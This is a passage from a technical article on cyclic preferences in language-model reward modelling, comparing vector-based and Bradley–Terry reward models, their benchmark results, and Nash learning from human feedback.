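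The two-out-of-three rule is arguably at fault, because it ignores how much better one answer is than another. If the judge instead added up points for each criterion, with 3 for best and 1 for worst, all three answers would get 6 and the cycle would disappear. This is a good reason to remove the cycle if the developer wants to measure overall quality, but a weaker one if the judge stands in for people who choose by the two-out-of-three rule.

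Among Liu and colleagues' four judge prompts, the more accurate ones generally produced more cycles, with a correlation of 0.98. If cycles came mainly from mistakes, we would expect the more accurate prompts to produce fewer. Ties may explain the pattern, since a prompt that leads to many ties would have fewer cycles and also fewer correct verdicts. Four prompts are too few to settle the matter.

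Before deleting the cyclic part of an AI judge's comparisons, a developer can repeat the comparisons, as with human raters, in both orders and with reworded instructions. If a cycle persists, the developer can ask the judge for a separate verdict on each criterion. If the rankings are consistent on every criterion, this suggests that the criteria conflict, and a model that keeps the cyclic part would preserve that information.

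## Training experiments: reward models that include a cyclic part

Some reward models keep the cyclic part by giving each response a vector, either in place of a score or alongside one. In tests on artificial cycles, they learn patterns that a Bradley–Terry model cannot. They also tend to score slightly higher on standard benchmarks, but the experiments do not show that cycles account for the gains. A model can do well on those benchmarks without a cyclic part.

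### A vector for each response

In the General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), a network reads a prompt and a response and produces a vector. In the simplest version each vector has two coordinates. If A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), the model sets

log odds that A beats B = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping A and B changes only the product's sign, as log odds require. This makes the product skew-symmetric. For longer vectors, the model computes one such product for each pair of coordinates, multiplies each by a factor that depends on the prompt, and adds the results.

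For vectors of length one, the product is the sine of the angle from A to B, measured counterclockwise. To make a cycle, we can place three vectors evenly around a circle:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The log odds that A beats B are 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. B beats C and C beats A with the same log odds, so each response beats the next 70% of the time. Multiplying the log odds by 0.8 gives the two-thirds majorities of Condorcet's circle.

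The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which every vector has the form (score, 1), so the product is A's score minus B's. With enough coordinates, the vectors can reproduce any log odds. Zhang and colleagues prove that n coordinates are enough for n responses if n is even.

The network processes each response only once, so comparing nine responses takes nine passes. A judge that processes two responses at a time needs 36 passes, or 72 to cover both orders. The vector model also cannot favor a response for coming first, because swapping the two responses only reverses the sign of the score.

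### Results on artificial cycles and on RewardBench

Zhang and colleagues built their test cycles from UltraFeedback, where each response has separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They judged each pair in a cycle by a different criterion, so A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on truthfulness, and C beat A on helpfulness. They made four such datasets, with 216 to 363 examples each. The General Preference Model got 100% of the comparisons right in all four, while a Bradley–Terry model got 50.0%, 61.6%, 62.4% and 62.9%.

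Any ranking of three responses gets either one or two of a cycle's three comparisons right, so the highest possible accuracy is 67%. Three of the four Bradley–Terry results are close to that limit, although the paper likens the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing.

The experiment shows that the vectors can store cycles. It provides little evidence about how the models handle new prompts, since they trained on a few hundred examples for 50 epochs and the test used the same datasets. It also doesn't measure how common cycles are, because the researchers created them by switching criteria.

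Zhang and colleagues argue that cycles also occur under fixed criteria, using three UltraFeedback answers about an arts center in Mississippi as an example. The cycle they describe is their own account of what different evaluators might prefer, not a record of comparisons. The ratings they list instead suggest that the third answer is the clear winner, since it has the highest total (17, against 14 and 13) and beats each of the others on more criteria than it loses.

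They also trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons from the public Skywork collection and tested them on the RewardBench benchmark. With the small language model Gemma-2B as the base, the best General Preference Model scored 82.3% and the Bradley–Terry model 74.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%.

Much of the large gain on Gemma-2B disappeared when Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, trained the same kinds of model again:

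| RewardBench average, Gemma-2B | Bradley–Terry | Two coordinates | Four coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | 79.8 | 81.0 | 80.8 |

The vector models scored about the same in both studies, but the Bradley–Terry model scored five points higher in the second. One possible reason is that Huang and colleagues multiplied the predicted log odds by ten in the loss for every model, while Zhang and colleagues describe this step only for their own model.

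### Adding a score to the vectors

Huang and colleagues point out that vectors with two coordinates cannot represent a cycle together with a response that beats everything in it. A response beats only those whose vectors lie within the half circle counterclockwise from its own, and the vectors of a cycle never all fit into one half circle. Four coordinates are enough for this case, but any fixed number can be too few for more complicated cycles.

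Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model therefore adds a score difference:

log odds that i beats j = s(i) − s(j) + the skew-symmetric product of i's and j's vectors.

A response with a high enough score now beats every member of the cycle, whatever the vectors contribute.

The two terms resemble the gradient and cyclic parts of the Hodge decomposition. But when all pairs carry equal weight, a cyclic part must average to zero over each response's opponents. The vector term does so only if the vectors themselves average to zero. Otherwise, each response's average product over all opponents acts as a second, hidden score. Training doesn't prevent this, because the loss depends only on the sum of the two terms.

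In the hybrid trained on Gemma-2B, the average vector was about (0.13, −0.51), which has a length of 0.53. Three vectors of length one spaced 73° apart, for example, have an average of the same length. With these vectors, the vector term makes A beat B and B beat C with log odds of 0.96, and A beat C with log odds of 0.55. These preferences contain no majority cycle, and 71% of their squared size is gradient. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the vector term may have absorbed some of the ranking. Applying Hodge decomposition to the trained model's predictions would show how much, but they don't report doing this.

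They tested the hybrid on prompts with four UltraFeedback responses, three in an artificial cycle and a fourth that beat them all. A model with only scores could get at most five of the six pairs right, or 83%. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75%, which is what a model gets if it knows the best response and guesses about the rest, and then rose toward 100% as the models learned the cycle. The hybrid found the best response sooner than a General Preference Model with four coordinates and ended with higher accuracy. A model with two coordinates and no score failed to capture the cycle.

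On RewardBench 2, the gains were much smaller:

| RewardBench 2 average | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General Preference Model, two coordinates | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| General Preference Model, four coordinates | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| Hybrid, score and two coordinates | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| Hybrid, score and four coordinates | 57.12 | 70.67 |

### Do the gains come from cycles?

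RewardBench 2 cannot test whether a model represents cycles. Most of its prompts have one good response and three worse ones, and a model passes if it ranks the good one first. All three comparisons involve the good response, so they cannot form a cycle, and a model that gives each response a single score can get 100%. The Ties section has several correct answers per question, but single scores can also rank all the correct answers above all the wrong ones.

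The training data may not contain cycles either. Huang and colleagues do not report how many loops or cycles the Skywork comparisons contain, and if each prompt has only one pair of responses, there are none. A cyclic part could still help if the network treats similar prompts alike, because comparisons from different prompts would then form loops. Nobody has shown that this happens in these data.

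Chance could account for gains of this size. The hybrid's average score is 1.23 points above the best alternative's on Gemma and 0.85 points above it on Llama. If two models got different results on one question in ten, the standard error of the difference between their averages would be about 0.9 points. The Ties percentages are all multiples of 1/102, so the hybrid's lead of 74.51% to 73.53% on Llama comes from a single question. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the scores vary between runs.

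Huang and colleagues also removed components of the hybrid one at a time. The average score rose in three of the 12 cases, though they say the results support their design. The best Llama result of all, 71.25, came from dropping the rule that vectors must have length one, which the paper introduces to help keep the vector term cyclic. The changes ranged from a loss of 1.14 points to a gain of 0.58, about as large as the gains over the Bradley–Terry model.

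A useful control would replace the vector term with a second score, multiplied by the same kind of prompt-dependent factor. This model would have some of the hybrid's extra flexibility but no cyclic part, so if it did as well as the hybrid, cycles would not be needed to explain the hybrid's gain. A direct test for cycles would need several responses per prompt and repeated votes on every pair, with some votes held back to check the predictions.

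### What a language model should do with a cycle

When preferences form a cycle, every response in it loses to some other response, so there may be no best one for the language model to learn. In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback. It treats training as a game in which two players respond to the same prompt, and each tries to write the response a randomly chosen rater would prefer. A player's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible responses. The goal is to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists.

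In rock–paper–scissors, the solution is to play each move a third of the time. A player who chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each can be exploited, because an opponent who always chooses paper wins 55% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Condorcet's balanced cycle has the same solution, a third for each response.

In an unbalanced cycle of three, the Nash solution gives each response a probability proportional to the majority margin between the other two. In the earlier example with groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, whose favorites are A, B and C, the margins over one half are 15 points for A over B, 25 for B over C and 10 for C over A, so the Nash solution is 50% A, 20% B and 30% C. If raters compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score because B has the highest average win rate, even though B is the least likely response under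 the Nash solution.

Munos and colleagues argue that such mixtures reflect the diversity of preferences better than a single response does. The example partly supports this claim, since all three groups get their favorite some of the time. But the probabilities do not match the groups' sizes. B is the favorite of 35% of raters but has a probability of 20%, while C is the favorite of 25% and has a probability of 30%.

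They also argue that the Nash solution is more stable. In their example, three types of rater are almost equally common, and their pooled preferences form a cycle. A tiny change in the proportions makes reward maximization switch entirely from one response to another, while the Nash probabilities barely change. This abrupt switch depends on training without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If one type makes up 32.3% of raters and the others 33.8% each, the two responses' scores differ by about 0.02. With a penalty weight β of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, reinforcement learning would make one response only 22% more frequent than the other.

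Liu and colleagues show that, with no tied pairs and a vanishingly small penalty, Nash learning settles on a single response if and only if that response beats every other one. Otherwise, it mixes responses. They also proved that majority cycles become almost certain as responses are added for a fixed panel.

If one response beats all the others, any policy that ever writes something else loses to it more than half the time, so the only solution is to write that response every time. Conversely, if the solution is a single response, no other response can beat it, because an opponent could then win by writing the response that does. Without ties, the single response therefore beats all the others. The solution cannot mix exactly two responses, because one beats the other and would therefore beat the mixture. So if no response beats all the others, the solution must mix at least three.

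A majority cycle alone is therefore not enough to produce a mixture. In the example where a fourth response beats all three members of a cycle by 51% to 53%, Nash learning always produces the fourth response, although almost half of raters prefer the other response in each comparison. Nash learning can also help when there is no majority cycle. If A beats B and C 60% of the time each and B beats C 88% of the time, Nash learning always produces A, while a Bradley–Terry model ranks B first.

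Liu and colleagues prove that such overall winners become rare as responses are added. With three raters and the same bounded weights as in their theorem on cycles, the chance that a winner exists falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses. Like that theorem, this result depends on the panel of raters being small.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) shows that Nash learning and reward-based training nearly agree when the cyclic part is small. In the version studied, which updates the policy repeatedly, the first update is almost the same as training on each response's average log odds against the starting model's responses. The cyclic remainder has an effect only from the second update on. The result requires the departure from additivity to be small on every pair, so a small cyclic share over a whole dataset does not guarantee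 agreement on every prompt.

Developers can also compute a Nash mixture without retraining the language model. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) samples a set of responses to a prompt and finds the mixture for that set. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size, so it would help to use the vector models, which need fewer network passes.

### Effects on trained language models

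Vector models have not consistently produced better language models. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with a vector model, the General Preference Model, and with a Bradley–Terry model. The versions trained with the General Preference Model won more often on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark graded by an AI judge, but their answers were also longer. After the benchmark's correction for length, they did worse than the Bradley–Terry versions in 10 of 12 comparisons.

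Huang and colleagues got better results with the hybrid. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three rounds, in which it wrote five responses per prompt and learned to favor those with the highest average probability of beating the others. One version of the hybrid changed the weights of the score and vector terms from round to round. The table gives win rates after the third round, with the base of the preference model in brackets:

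| Preference model | AlpacaEval (Gemma) | AlpacaEval (Llama) | Arena-Hard (Gemma) | Arena-Hard (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 40.08 | 40.56 | 40.9 | 43.7 |
| General Preference Model | 40.25 | 41.14 | 42.1 | 41.2 |
| Hybrid, fixed weights | 43.00 | 40.62 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Hybrid, changing weights | 44.75 | 41.90 | 46.8 | 44.7 |

The hybrid with changing weights came first in every column, by a clear margin with Gemma but by less than a point with Llama. On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, its Llama version scored 7.86, below both the Bradley–Terry version (7.99) and the untrained model (8.07). GPT models graded all three benchmarks. On a sample of 500 AlpacaEval pairs, a human evaluator agreed with the AI judge 88% of the time.

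When the weights changed between rounds, the vector term's weight was 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. After the first round, the Gemma version with changing weights already scored 40.33 on AlpacaEval, compared with 37.35 for Bradley–Terry and 39.72 for the hybrid with fixed weights. Its three-point lead over Bradley–Terry therefore appeared before the vector term entered the reward. The vector term may have helped indirectly, since the network learned both terms together, but doubling the weight of the scores in that round may also have helped.

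Huang and colleagues also tried more extreme weights with the Llama-based hybrid. These are the AlpacaEval results after three rounds:

| Score weight by round | Vector weight by round | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00, 2.41, 2.15 | −1.00, −0.41, −0.15 | 40.15 |
| 2.00, 1.71, 1.58 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 41.90 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 40.62 |
| 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 2.00, 1.71, 1.58 | 38.66 |
| −1.00, −0.41, −0.15 | 3.00, 2.41, 2.15 | 37.27 |
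| No training | No training | 33.13 |

In the first row, training favored the opposite of what the vector term had learned, yet the result was only half a point below the result with equal weights. In the fifth row, training favored the opposite of the scores and followed the vector term, and the language model still improved by four points over no training. A purely cyclic term should give little consistent guidance about overall quality, so the vector term had most likely learned much of the ranking too. The nonzero average vector in the Gemma version also suggests this.

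*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. Its method scored 56.51% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.92% for reinforcement learning with a Bradley–Terry model. The method uses a General Preference Model with six coordinates and treats each pair of coordinates as a separate dimension of quality. In each dimension, it averages a response's log odds against the other sampled responses, then rescales the averages so that no dimension dominates. It also adjusts the weights if training starts to exploit a single dimension.

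The averaging step removes the cyclic part within each group of responses, just as it does in the least-squares formula. Cycles can affect training only gradually, as the language model starts writing different responses and so changes what each response is compared with. Umer and colleagues credit the gain mainly to the separate dimensions and the control of exploitation. Their comparison supports this, because 8-billion-parameter General Preference Models scored only about 39% with two other training methods.

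### The risk of preserving raters' errors

A cycle that a model reproduces perfectly may not reflect real preferences. Xing shows that uneven attention alone can make cycle sums nonzero. A vector model would learn this distortion and any chance cycles in the votes along with real preferences, whereas a Bradley–Terry model leaves out the whole cyclic part.

Keeping the distortion can still lead to a better choice. In Xing's example with log odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0, A is truly the best response, but raters barely notice its advantages. The vectors (1, 0) for A, (5, 0.4) for B and (0, 0.4) for C reproduce these numbers. Nash learning correctly chooses A, while the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first. Uneven attention makes A's majorities smaller but does not reverse them, and A is the Nash solution as long as it beats both B and C, by any margin.

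Errors that reverse a majority are more harmful. In the earlier example of three answers that become slightly more accurate and slightly longer, raters who overlook small differences in accuracy produce a majority cycle. When the majorities are equal, a model trained with Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time, including the least accurate. A Bradley–Terry model would score all three equally, so it would not favor the most accurate answer either.

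Leaving out the cyclic part also does not reliably remove errors, because scores can represent some of them, such as a consistent preference for familiar formats. The objection is therefore a reason to check what causes a cycle before training on it, since the training loss treats a cycle caused by careless reading the same as one caused by conflicting tastes.
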